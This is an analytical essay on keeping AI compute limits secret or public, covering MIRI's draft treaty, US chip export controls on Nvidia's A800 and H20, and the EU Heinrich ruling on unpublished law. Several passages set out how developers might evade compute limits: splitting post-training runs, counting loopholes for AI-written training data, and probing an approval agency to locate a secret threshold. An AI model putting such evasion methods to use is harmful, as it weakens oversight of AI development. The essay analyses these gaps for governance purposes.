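A would-be builder would learn very little from the figure of 10²⁴. If he trained a model with slightly more compute than that, he would probably get something like DeepSeek-V3, which he could have downloaded for free. He would learn that MIRI considered the limit safe, but not how far above it the danger begins, which MIRI doesn't know either.

A limit based on evidence of danger would be more informative. Suppose officials discovered that a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations could automate AI research, and set the limit at 2 × 10²⁵ in response. Anyone who guessed their reasoning would know roughly how large a training run to attempt, which would make the number a mild information hazard.

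Changes to the limit might reveal more than the limit itself. The agency would test new models to decide whether its thresholds were still safe, and MIRI's draft would keep the details of those tests secret by default. But if the director-general suddenly cut the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³, laboratories would suspect that the tests had found something alarming at about that scale. Many would also guess that someone had discovered a much more efficient way to train models. The agency could hide some of this by lowering the limit on a fixed schedule, which algorithmic progress would justify anyway, but an emergency cut between the scheduled ones would still stand out.

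### The list of restricted research

Better algorithms can quickly weaken a compute limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress. Article VIII of their draft therefore restricts research as well as training.

The research restrictions cover distributed training, better chips, more efficient methods, and training methods designed specifically to evade the compute limits. A division of the agency classifies research in these areas as either controlled, which may continue under monitoring, or banned, which nobody may conduct, fund, teach or publish. Work on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, is unrestricted as long as it doesn't advance general abilities.

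A builder could learn from the list of restricted research which methods might work, as well as learning from the compute limit how much training is illegal. The version of *Article VIII* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is more specific than the report's. It restricts training methods optimised for consumer hardware and any research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The report's list omits both, but its commentary mentions brain-inspired AI and connectomics, the mapping of connections in the brain, as fields the agency might one day restrict. The commentary also argues that much better algorithms must be possible, since people learn from far less data than machines do.

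Categories this broad reveal little, but rulings on individual techniques would reveal more, because the officials who made them would have seen the secret test results. If they moved a technique from controlled to banned, a laboratory outside the treaty could infer that the technique was worth trying.

The drafters also suggest a whitelist, which would reveal less. Monitored training runs could use only the techniques on it, and MIRI expects these to be methods that existed before the treaty. A reader could not tell whether a missing technique was dangerously powerful or simply new. But the whitelist applies only to training runs above 10²² operations, so it would not tell a mathematician working on paper which ideas to avoid.

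### A duty to answer questions

Under the draft, that mathematician could ask the agency's research division, which must answer questions from researchers, organisations and governments about where restricted research begins and where controlled research becomes banned. The commentary compares this to the National Nuclear Security Administration, which decides day to day exactly which nuclear information is secret under American law.

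The duty would give researchers the fair warning that Fuller wanted from a legal system, but every answer would also reveal something. If a researcher asks about a new way to train models with less data and the agency says it is banned, he learns that the best-informed officials in the world think it might work. An honest researcher would then drop the idea, but a dishonest one could send in twenty half-formed ideas and pursue whichever ones the agency banned.

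The agency could make its answers less useful to him by classing every unfamiliar method as controlled until it had time to review it. "Controlled" would then mean only that the method was new. But this would lead to a lot of pointless monitoring, and the eventual bans would reveal as much as before.

Researchers would have their own reason not to ask the agency whether their work is legal, because Article X requires the agency to pass everything it receives that bears on compliance to the United States and China, unfiltered. A French laboratory that asked about a new method might be describing it to two foreign governments. If the laboratory didn't ask, it could break the ban by accident, and the agency would miss an early sign of progress that it badly needed to know about.

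### Who has to know the limits

It would be hard to keep the list of banned research secret because many people would need to read it. Each country would have to contact researchers who work close to the restricted areas and explain the categories to them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers and that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Lecturers would also need to know what they could no longer teach. Each member country also appoints a representative to the research division, so every member government could learn what was on the list.

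Fewer people would need to know the compute limits, but the American and Chinese governments would both have to know them. Neither would trust the other to keep its promises, so each would send inspectors to training sites and run its own intelligence effort. An American inspector in a Chinese data centre could not approve a training run without knowing how large a run is legal. The draft also forbids the agency to withhold anything from either government.

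A limit known only to the two governments might work if only government laboratories trained AI, but private companies do most of the training and would have to know when to stop. Other countries would need to know even more urgently, because Article XII allows members to act against any country that is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the limits, even if it never signed the treaty. Members would normally start with sanctions but could go as far as sabotage or air strikes. The attacker has to state publicly which activities it is targeting. A threat of force deters only those who know what would provoke it, and the drafters say they made the article so explicit because clarity strengthens deterrence.

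Most of what the draft withholds is evidence about particular models, such as test results, training data and trade secrets. The drafts differ over who may see it. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, the agency keeps information about declared training runs from all members unless it finds a violation. In the November report, the agency shares that information with the United States and China, presumably because they would not otherwise believe the agency.

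The annotations also suggest that a real treaty might leave its numbers out of the main text. Countries that signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty settled the details of inspections in separate agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency, parts of which are confidential. A compute limit would be easier to update in an annex, and the annex could still be public.

### Compute limits already in law

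Governments that have put compute thresholds into law have published them. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, the first threshold appeared in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked. The limits in MIRI's draft treaty are much lower than the legal thresholds for general-purpose models.

| Operations | Rule | What happens above it |
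|---|---|---|
| 10²² | MIRI's draft | The developer needs permission and accepts monitoring |
| 10²³ | MIRI's draft, post-training | Illegal |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI's draft, all training | Illegal |
| 10²⁵ | European Union's AI Act | The law presumes a systemic risk and adds safety duties |
| 10²⁶ | Biden's order, 2023 (revoked) | The developer reports to the federal government |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | The developer publishes safety information, with some redactions |

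These laws would be the natural place to look for developers who design training runs to fall just below a legal limit. *The Inference Gap* argues that developers could keep a training run below a threshold and compensate by using more computation when the model runs. However, there seems to be no clearly documented case of a developer keeping a training run below a legal limit to escape the law.

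Companies' response to the European threshold is weak evidence of how they would respond to a ban. About 30 models had passed 10²⁵ operations by 2025, which suggests that the threshold has not been much of a barrier. But a company that crosses it takes on tests and paperwork, a small burden in exchange for a better model. The early models, starting with GPT-4 in 2023, also came out before the AI Act was law. A company facing prison sentences would have far more reason to stay just below the threshold.

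Designing to the limit would also be hard to detect. One method is to look for an unusual number of models just below the threshold, as tax researchers look for incomes just below the point where a higher rate begins. But many AI companies do not disclose their training compute, and Scher and colleagues note that only some models have confident estimates. If an outside estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, regulators cannot use it to distinguish a model that stopped at 9.9 × 10²⁴ from one that went well past 10²⁵.

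Even with good data, outsiders could misread why a developer stayed below a threshold. OpenAI trained its open model gpt-oss-120B with about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the European threshold. The model uses only 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters at a time, which reduces the computation needed to run and train it, but a suspicious official might think OpenAI was avoiding the threshold. DeepSeek's models also fall below the European threshold, and American export limits have restricted the chips Chinese companies can buy.

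Another reason to use less compute in training is that developers can now get some of the same ability by using more compute when the model runs. Since late 2024 they have sold "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On some tests, an ordinary model would need ten times the training compute to do as well. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) measured this trade-off on a set of difficult science questions. Models trained with about 10²⁵ operations reached a score of 70 percent using 111,300 tokens, the word fragments that such models read and write. Models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens to reach the same score.

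Ruiloba Portilla describes this as a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but his own token counts give a factor of 14. Using more tokens can only partly replace training, because scores stop improving after enough tokens and models with more training stay ahead at any given number of tokens. He concludes that training thresholds remain useful, though regulators should allow for the ability a model can gain after training. A company that trains a model less and lets it think longer may be avoiding a law or just saving money.

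### What counts as an operation

A company can know the exact limit and still be unsure whether it has crossed it. MIRI admits that experts have not settled how to count training compute, and the treaty text has several gaps.

The draft treaty closes one loophole. Chips calculate faster with shorter, less precise numbers, and a developer might argue that these calculations should count for less. The draft counts either the raw total of operations or the equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so 8-bit operations count in full. If officials scale by the length of the numbers, as the draft does when it measures chip capacity, a run of 6 × 10²³ operations in 32-bit numbers would count as 1.2 × 10²⁴ and be illegal.

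The draft's limits apply to a "training run", and its definition of the term doesn't settle whether successive runs on the same model add up. Twenty rounds of post-training at 9 × 10²¹ operations each would total 1.8 × 10²³, well above the limit for post-training, although no single round would be large enough to report. California avoids this problem by counting later fine-tuning towards its total. The draft has a similar rule for hardware, which forbids countries to split up groups of chips to escape monitoring.

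The largest gap concerns training data written by AI models. The draft defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. Suppose a company has an existing model write millions of worked solutions and then trains a new model on them. The old model's parameters don't change while it writes, so on a plain reading none of the computation used to write the solutions counts as training. Ruiloba Portilla found that the cost of running AI systems through one broad set of tests, at a given level of performance, has been falling about 73-fold a year, so this kind of data is getting cheaper to produce. He could not tell from the figures whether companies were using it to build better and better models. Inspectors would at least see the data for any run above 10²² operations.

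### If the limit were secret

The following illustration shows what might happen if an agency kept the number to itself. The secret limit is 10²⁴ operations. Developers know only that it lies between 10²³ and 10²⁵, and they consider every point in that range equally likely on a logarithmic scale. In other words, they think the limit is as likely to be in the lower tenfold band as in the upper one. For a developer who trains with C operations, the chance of breaking the ban appears to be:

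P = (log₁₀ C − 23) / 2

Each developer trains the largest model that keeps this chance at or below the risk it will accept.

| Risk the developer accepts | Operations it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3 × 10²³ | Stops about eight times too low |
| 25% | 3.2 × 10²³ | Stops about three times too low |
| 50% | 10²⁴ | Stops exactly at the limit, by luck |
| 75% | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | Breaks the ban about threefold |

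The most careful developer uses only one-eighth of the compute the law allows. If algorithms improve threefold a year, that puts it nearly two years behind what it could legally build. The reckless developer trains a model that the law was supposed to prevent. A public limit might have stopped it at 10²⁴, if it was willing to obey a limit it knew. Secrecy does keep companies from designing to the limit in this example, but mainly those that were unlikely to cause trouble.

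Heavy penalties would make developers more cautious, which would reduce violations but also deter more lawful work. Greater uncertainty about the limit would deter lawful work too. If developers thought the limit could be anywhere from 10²² to 10²⁶, a company that accepted a 5 percent risk of exceeding it would stop at 1.6 × 10²², about 63 times below the actual limit.

These developers had to guess because they could not ask. But an agency that approves training runs in advance, like the one in MIRI's draft, must allow or refuse each proposal. In the same illustration, a developer could use those rulings to find the secret limit. It first proposes a run of 10²⁴ operations, the middle of the range, and the agency allows it. It then proposes 3.2 × 10²⁴, the middle of the remaining range on a logarithmic scale, and the agency refuses. The agency also refuses the next five proposals, which are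 for 1.8, 1.33, 1.15, 1.07 and 1.04 × 10²⁴ operations.

After seven rulings, the developer knows that the limit lies between 1.00 and 1.04 × 10²⁴. Each ruling halves the remaining range, so the original two orders of magnitude shrink to 2/2⁷, or about 0.016, which is a factor of roughly 1.04. This locates the limit to within about 4 percent, much more precisely than outsiders estimate most companies' training compute. The developer did this on paper, without having to train seven models.

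An agency could allow each company only one proposal a year, but seven companies could share their results. It could consider only projects with money and chips already committed, which would make proposals expensive, but an honest company would then have to commit the money before finding out whether its project was legal. The agency could also refuse proposals without giving a reason. The inspectors in MIRI's draft may turn down a run because of its techniques or its data, so a refusal would not prove that the run was too large. But a developer whose run was approved would know that its size was legal, unless the run came under one of the draft's exemptions for uses such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

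## Published limits and private letters in US controls on AI chips

Designing to the limit is easier to document for AI chips than for training runs. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, has designed at least three chips to fall just below a legal limit. Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to export powerful AI chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, has usually published the exact limits, but twice it first set a new limit in a private letter to Nvidia.

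Companies can apply for a licence to export chips above the limit, so these controls are not quite a prohibition. But under the 2022 rules, officials had to presume refusal for most applications to export to China, which made the limit work much like a ban for chip designers.

### The letter of August 2022

On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, starting at once, to send its A100 chip or the forthcoming H100 to China or Russia. According to Converge Digest's *US blocks shipments of NVIDIA's A100* (2022), the requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak computing speed and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. ITPro's *US imposes sanctions on Nvidia's chip sales in China* (2022) quotes the government as saying that the chips risked ending up in military use. Nvidia sold nothing to Russian customers but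 had expected about $400 million of Chinese sales that quarter.

Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. Export regulations restrict some items by listing them and others by what the buyer will do with them. Restrictions based on use normally bind only an exporter who knows about the dangerous use. But if an official tells a company by letter that there is an "unacceptable risk" of such a use, the company then needs a licence, even for an unlisted item. The 2022 letter rested on section 744.21 of the regulations, which concerns military uses in China, Russia and four other countries, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's newsletter *Trade Matters* (2022). The firm added that the bureau rarely sends such letters.

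The Bureau of Industry and Security created a similar power for supercomputers a few weeks later, and its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) sets out the terms. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, may give notice to a particular company. The notice can cover any item under the bureau's authority, and it can be oral as long as a written one follows within two working days. A company that receives no notice must still obey the general restriction on supercomputers.

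Nvidia itself made the August letter public five days after receiving it, by describing the new requirement in a filing to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The trade journal WorldECR reprinted the wording in *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* (2022). finanzen.at (2022) reported that Nvidia's shares fell by more than 6 percent in after-hours trading.

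The filing gave no numbers for the limit, only a comparison with the A100. But Nvidia's public brochures listed the A100's speeds as 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 600 gigabytes a second to and from other chips. If officials define a secret limit by reference to a product already on sale, competitors can come close to working it out.

### Two conditions in October 2022

On 7 October 2022, six weeks after the letter, the bureau published limits that applied to every company. A chip needed a licence if it met two conditions. It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and its computing speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on, came to 4,800 or more. The bureau had set the first limit exactly at the A100's level and the second 4 percent below the A100's score of 312 × 16 = 4,992.

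Because the limit applied only to chips that met both conditions, Nvidia needed to change only one of a chip's speeds. Within weeks it was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with the same computing speed but with its data exchange cut to 400 gigabytes a second. The limit covered any chip that a user could reprogram to reach 600, but Nvidia said the A800 could not be reprogrammed this way. In 2023 it made the same change to the H100 and called the result the H800.

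Companies train large models on thousands of chips that have to keep exchanging results, so slower links between the chips leave them waiting. But engineers can reorganise the work so that the chips keep calculating during these exchanges. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and its technical report describes the software the company wrote for this purpose. The H800's computing speed was more than three times the speed at which the limit began.

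The Bureau of Industry and Security later acknowledged in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it had learned of chips outside the controls with "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

### The 2023 limits and the H20

The bureau released new limits on 17 October 2023. It dropped the condition on data exchange and kept the figure of 4,800, which it now applied to a more carefully defined measure called total processing performance (TPP):

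TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion times per second the chip can, at its theoretical peak, multiply two numbers and add a third. The formula doubles this because the industry counts each multiplication and addition as two operations. If a chip can work with numbers of several lengths, the highest result counts. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

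The bureau also added a second measure, performance density, to stop customers from replacing one forbidden chip with several smaller ones:

Performance density = TPP / die area

The die is the piece of silicon that does the computing, and the bureau measures its area in square millimetres, excluding parts made with older transistor designs. The A100 has a score of 4,992 and a die of 826 square millimetres. If a company split its design into three equal chips, each would score 1,664, far below 4,800, but would have the same density as the A100, 6.0, because its area would also be a third as large.

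For chips that a company designs or markets for data centres, the two measures give these limits:

| TPP | Performance density | Export to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Needs a licence, which officials presume they will refuse |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Needs a licence, which officials presume they will refuse |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Company must notify the bureau first |
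| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Company must notify the bureau first |

Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20. Its advertised peak is 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 74 MacTOPS, and its die measures about 814 square millimetres.

TPP = 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368

Performance density = 2,368 / 814 = 2.9

The H20's processing performance is 1.3 percent below 2,400. A chip below that figure still falls in the notification band if its density is 3.2 or more, but the H20's density is 9 percent below 3.2. Nvidia could therefore sell it without a licence or a notification.

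The H20's large die helped keep its density down. The chip uses the same design of die as the H100 with much of its computing power switched off, and the idle silicon still counts towards the area. If the die had been smaller than 740 square millimetres, the same speed would have given a density above 3.2 and Nvidia would have had to notify the bureau.

The table below applies both sets of limits to the five chips, using Nvidia's advertised speeds.

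| Chip | Data exchange (GB/s) | TPP | Density | Licence under 2022 limits? | Licence under 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 900 | About 15,800 | 19 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 400 | About 15,800 | 19 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | No | No |

### Notification instead of secrecy

The notification band keeps every number public while offering a way to deal with chips designed to fall just within the limit. Before the first shipment to China under a purchase order, the exporter tells the bureau what it plans to send. The bureau and other agencies then have 25 days to review the chip and the buyer. If they object, the exporter needs a licence. Otherwise, it receives a confirmation number and may ship. Exporters may not use this route to send chips to military buyers.

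A company that designs a chip to score 4,700 must therefore show it to the regulators who set the limit at 4,800. The regulators can block the chip without changing the rules, and the company knows this in advance. The company gets an answer in under a month. The monitored range in MIRI's draft treaty is stricter, because a developer must wait for written approval.

A band's weakness is that a company can design a chip to fall just below its lower edge, as Nvidia did with the H20. The band still had a large effect, because without it Nvidia could have sold a data-centre chip with nearly twice the H20's processing performance, as long as the die was large enough to keep the density below 5.92.

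The bureau also had to decide how to treat video game chips, some of which are fast enough to train AI. A gaming chip falls under the notification duty if it scores 4,800 or more, and under neither control if it scores less. This part of the rule depends on whether a company "designed or marketed" the chip for data centres, which is easier to manipulate than a measurement.

### What the measures missed

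The 2023 limits were based on how fast a chip calculates. A chip also has to read from its memory, and the H20 can read about 4.0 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35 for the standard H100. Memory speed matters little in training but a great deal when a company runs a finished model.

Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte. To produce one token, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes. That takes the H20 about 17.5 milliseconds and the H100 about 20.9. The arithmetic for the same token, about 140 billion operations, takes the H20 half a millisecond. So the H20 answers a single user faster than the H100, although it has about 15 percent of the H100's processing performance. The H100 is faster when a company serves many users at once, because the chip can then read the memory once for several answers.

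This strength became more valuable as reasoning models spread, because they produce many more tokens per answer. In early 2025 Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were ordering more H20s to meet demand for DeepSeek's cheap models, according to a Reuters report by Nellis.

On 9 April 2025 the government informed Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that achieved the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof", as Nvidia (2025) told investors. The reason this time was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. This reason matches the power the bureau gave itself in October 2022 to inform companies of such requirements. On 14 April officials added that the requirement would last indefinitely, and Nvidia disclosed it the next day. Data Center Dynamics' *US govt imposes restrictions on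 Nvidia H20s* noted press reports from earlier that week that the administration had decided against restricting the chip. Fortune (2025) reported that the controls also covered the MI308, a chip from Nvidia's rival AMD.

Nvidia at first expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion for unsold chips and supplies it had promised to buy. In its May results, Nvidia (2025) put the charge at $4.5 billion, about as much as the $4.6 billion of H20s it had sold that quarter. The analyst Richard Windsor wrote in Mobile World Live's *Nvidia to write off $5.5B as US expands chip curbs* that Nvidia had little hope of selling the remaining chips elsewhere, because customers in other countries could buy much faster ones.

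A published rule already restricted the use that worried the officials. Since 2022, exporters have needed a licence for any advanced chip they know is going into a Chinese supercomputer. The bureau defines a supercomputer as one that can perform 200,000 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers, or half as many on 64-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. One policy group argued that Tencent had very likely broken this rule by installing H20s in a centre for training large models, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. If so, the bureau was failing to enforce a catch-all clause it already had. The letter made enforcement easier because officials no longer had to show that Nvidia knew where the chips were going.

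### The case for letters and the objections

Officials can send a letter in a day, whereas a full rule-making takes months. The bureau made a similar argument for publishing the October 2022 limits without asking for comments first, saying that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts for supercomputers. That danger is real, but a government can act quickly without keeping the limits private if it publishes them first and takes comments afterwards. The rule published in October 2022 took effect the same day for some chip-making equipment and two weeks later for chips.

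The bureau has also used a letter to apply a published rule early. The limits published in October 2023 were due to take effect in November, but Nvidia disclosed that on 23 October the government had told it to apply them immediately to its data-centre chips with a score of 4,800 or more.

Letters can also be more precise than a general limit, which covers products its drafters never considered. After October 2022, exporters had to ask whether the new controls covered network routers and DNA sequencing machines. A letter that names the A100 avoids this uncertainty. A few letters may be enough when only two or three companies make the dangerous product.

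With a private letter, foreign buyers also get no warning, and foreign chip designers do not learn which abilities worry American officials. That secrecy lasted less than a week each time, because Nvidia has shareholders and the losses were too large to hide from them. A privately owned AI laboratory would have less reason to disclose such a letter, so an order to stop a line of research might stay secret for years.

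The most practical objection to a letter is that outsiders cannot correct it. The bureau received 43 public comments on its October 2022 rule. Several commenters pointed out that the rule had not defined "operations" clearly, so two exporters could calculate different speeds for the same chip. The bureau agreed and worked with its technical advisers on the formula for total processing performance. Only the bureau and the company would see an error of that kind in a letter, and the company might prefer not to report it.

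Letters can also treat competitors unequally. Global Trade Alert's *Government restricts the export of NVIDIA chips to China and Russia* classes the August 2022 measure as "firm-specific". For the next six weeks, a rival that had an equally fast chip but no letter could have sold it to a Chinese company, unless the rival knew of a military use. The government reduced this unfairness by also restricting AMD, but it can send letters only to companies it has identified.

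A company without a letter may also have trouble working out what it is allowed to do. After April 2025, a chip designer could have learned from Nvidia's filing that officials now cared about memory. But the filing didn't make clear whether a chip with 90 percent of the H20's memory bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth would achieve the "combination" it mentioned, or whether the same limit applied to other companies.

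Publishing a rule does not remove all such doubts. In May 2026 the bureau had to issue guidance saying that the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies also needed licences. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains that this requirement dated from 2023. The bureau had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce parts of a newer rule, and the guidance confirmed that the older requirement still applied. Because both rules were public, the companies' lawyers could at least read them and argue about them.

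### Limits drawn around products

The Biden administration issued the newer rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025. It covered chips and the parameters of the most advanced closed models, starting with those trained using 10²⁶ operations or more, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The Trump administration preferred to bargain over sales. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales to China in a deal for export licences, according to The Independent's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory.

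A rule of January 2026 expressed that decision as numerical thresholds. Officials now consider applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to the Compute Law Blog. Memory speed, which officials had previously restricted in a private letter, thus became part of a published limit. The rule also limits quantity. Together, the chips a company sends to China may have no more than half the total processing performance of those it ships to American customers, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains.

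The H200 is well below both figures, with a score of about 15,800 and a memory speed of 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, which the policy also covers, scores about 20,900, less than half a percent below the limit and closer than the H20 came to 2,400. But AMD launched the MI325X in 2024, long before the rule, so officials presumably chose a limit that would let it through. An investigator who finds a product just below a limit therefore needs to know whether the product or the limit came first.

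The limits are public, but the bureau's decisions on individual licences are mostly not. A statute requires the bureau to withhold licensing information, to protect business secrets, unless it decides that release is in the national interest. Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) carried a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that the bureau had approved about ten Chinese buyers for up to 75,000 chips each. A committee of the House of Representatives published the totals in November 2026. HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026) reports that by 11 May the bureau had approved 879,868 chips, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had requested. A company whose chip needs a licence can read the limit, but it has little evidence of how officials choose between applicants.

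By then the Chinese government was restricting the trade more than the US government was. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them without saying why. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Chinese companies had also been able to use American chips without importing them. In November the bureau issued rules that bar advanced chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

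### Whether publication was to blame

Nvidia read the two published limits and within weeks was selling the A800, which satisfied the rule and kept all of the A100's computing speed. A year later the bureau fixed the problem by dropping the condition on data exchange, and it kept the public figure of 4,800. If it had done so in 2022, the A800 and the H800 would both have needed licences from the start, so the A800 does not prove that a government should keep its limits secret.

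Keeping the limit private would not have helped much, because Nvidia was the company that had to obey it. Nvidia learned roughly where the limit lay from the letter of August 2022, and in a filing five days later it already mentioned "alternative" products that Chinese customers might buy. Hiding the limit from Nvidia too would have been impractical, because a chip takes years and a lot of money to design, and few companies would start without knowing whether they could sell it.

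Publication did let Nvidia design chips closer to the limit. If it had known only that the 2023 limit was somewhere near 2,400, it might have stopped at 2,000 to be safe, and the H20 would have been about 16 percent slower. That is a real benefit of secrecy, but it is small compared with the effect of the A800, which kept all of the A100's computing speed. Publication also helped the bureau find its mistake. The bureau credited press reports and public comments, along with intelligence, for showing it what to fix.

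People disagree about whether Nvidia did anything wrong. The bureau had said it wanted to restrict trade only as far as national security required, which implies that sales below the limit were welcome. It also told exporters that their compliance programmes "are designed to follow the rules as they are written". Yet it called the use of many smaller chips a "workaround". In December 2023 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that if a company redesigned a chip to get around a limit and the new chip let China do advanced AI, she would restrict that chip the next day.

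The A800 was legal, but it defeated the purpose of the rule, since a Chinese company could train nearly the same models with it. The H20 came much closer to what the 2023 rule was meant to allow. The rule was mainly about training, and a buyer would need almost seven H20s to match the processing performance of one H100. Nvidia sold the H20 openly for more than a year before the government objected. By then, running models mattered more than it had in 2023, and officials had a new concern that their old measure did not cover.

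The letter of April 2025 gave chip companies a good reason to design their products further below the published limits, because the H20 had complied with those limits and still cost Nvidia $4.5 billion. Eight months later the president agreed to let China buy the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance. A company that watched both decisions might conclude that it would gain more from lobbying the government than from designing chips well below the limits.

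## The European Union's unpublished list of articles banned from aircraft

Unlike Nvidia, which received letters about its restrictions, air passengers in the European Union could not read the rules they had to follow. In 2003 the European Commission, the EU's executive, adopted aviation security rules whose whole substance was in an unpublished annex. Airport staff enforced those rules against a man carrying tennis rackets, and his court case led to the clearest European ruling on secret law.

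### Tennis rackets in Vienna

On 25 September 2005 Gottfried Heinrich arrived at security at Vienna airport with tennis rackets in his cabin baggage. Staff told him rackets were prohibited and refused to let him through. He boarded the plane with them anyway, and staff ordered him off. He then asked a court in Lower Austria to declare that the staff had acted illegally.

Two sets of EU rules applied to him. One was a public regulation from 2002, which banned articles that someone could use to attack an aircraft. Its published list of examples included "Bludgeons: Blackjacks, billy clubs, baseball clubs or similar instruments", and a reader might have been unsure whether this covered tennis rackets. The other, more detailed set was in the annex to a 2003 Commission regulation. Only people authorised by a member state or the Commission could see the annex. The stated reason was "to prevent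 unlawful acts".

The Commission departed from this position in January 2004, when it issued a press release that described some of the banned items. The same month it amended the secret annex and acknowledged in the amendment's preamble that the public needed a list of prohibited articles and that passengers should hear about all of them by check-in, but it still did not publish the annex.

There is a reasonable argument for hiding such a list, because an attacker who has it can look for a weapon that isn't on it. But he could also learn whether an item was banned by taking it to security in his bag, where the worst likely outcome was losing the item. The 2004 preamble contained a better safeguard. It stated that no list could be complete and that national authorities should be free to ban other articles. A catch-all clause of that kind works just as well when the list is public.

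### What the judges decided

The Austrian court asked the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, whether an unpublished part of a regulation could be binding. The German, French and British governments argued that the judges should not answer. France added that Austria could ban articles from aircraft regardless of what happened to the EU list. The judges took the case because the Austrian authorities had relied on the EU rules to stop Heinrich.

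The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 10 March 2009. Gottfried Heinrich* (2009) starts from the EC Treaty, which required the Commission to publish its regulations in the *Official Journal*, the EU's legal gazette, before they could take effect. The judges also relied on the principle of legal certainty, under which people must be able to find out exactly what the law requires of them before anyone enforces it. They applied this principle to "natural and legal persons", which includes companies.

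The judges accepted that the rules seemed to be mainly for the authorities, but said that a rule requiring staff to take away a passenger's belongings also imposes a duty on the passenger. They added that if EU law obliges a member state to impose duties on people, both the national measure and the EU regulation behind it must be public. Otherwise nobody could ask a national court whether the national measure matched the regulation.

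The 2002 regulation allowed secrecy for performance criteria and acceptance tests for equipment, detailed procedures containing sensitive information, and detailed criteria for exempting people from security measures. At the hearing the Commission conceded that a list of prohibited articles was none of these. The Commission therefore had no legal basis for keeping changes to the list secret.

The judges never established whether the annex mentioned tennis rackets, or even whether it changed the public list. They thought it probably did change the list, since the Commission had written about the need for a new one. But as the European Court of Justice's *A list of articles prohibited on board aeroplanes cannot be enforced* (2009) explains, they could not make a finding about an unpublished annex, so they had to rule that if it added to the list, the additions could not bind passengers.

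### A narrower remedy than Sharpston wanted

Advocate General Eleanor Sharpston, an independent adviser to the court, had recommended a much harsher ruling before the judges deliberated. In April 2008 she urged them to declare the whole 2003 regulation non-existent, which would have meant that it had never had any legal effect.

The European Court of Justice's *Advocate General Sharpston suggests that the implementing regulation on aviation security* (2008) summarises her reasons. An annex is part of the law it belongs to, and if lawmakers could leave annexes unpublished, they could avoid the duty to publish by moving everything important into one. The Commission had deliberately left this annex unpublished, and did so again each time it amended it. She also found a "fundamental absurdity" in the 2004 press release. If the list had to be secret, the Commission had broken the law by describing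 it to journalists; otherwise, it should have printed the list in the *Official Journal*.

The judges agreed with her about passengers, holding that the annex had "no binding force in so far as it seeks to impose obligations on individuals", but they did not declare any part of the regulation invalid. They noted that governments still had to keep prohibited articles off aircraft under the public regulation of 2002. Austria, Poland and Britain had asked them to keep the annex in force until the Commission could replace it, but the judges refused to do this for the parts that bound individuals.

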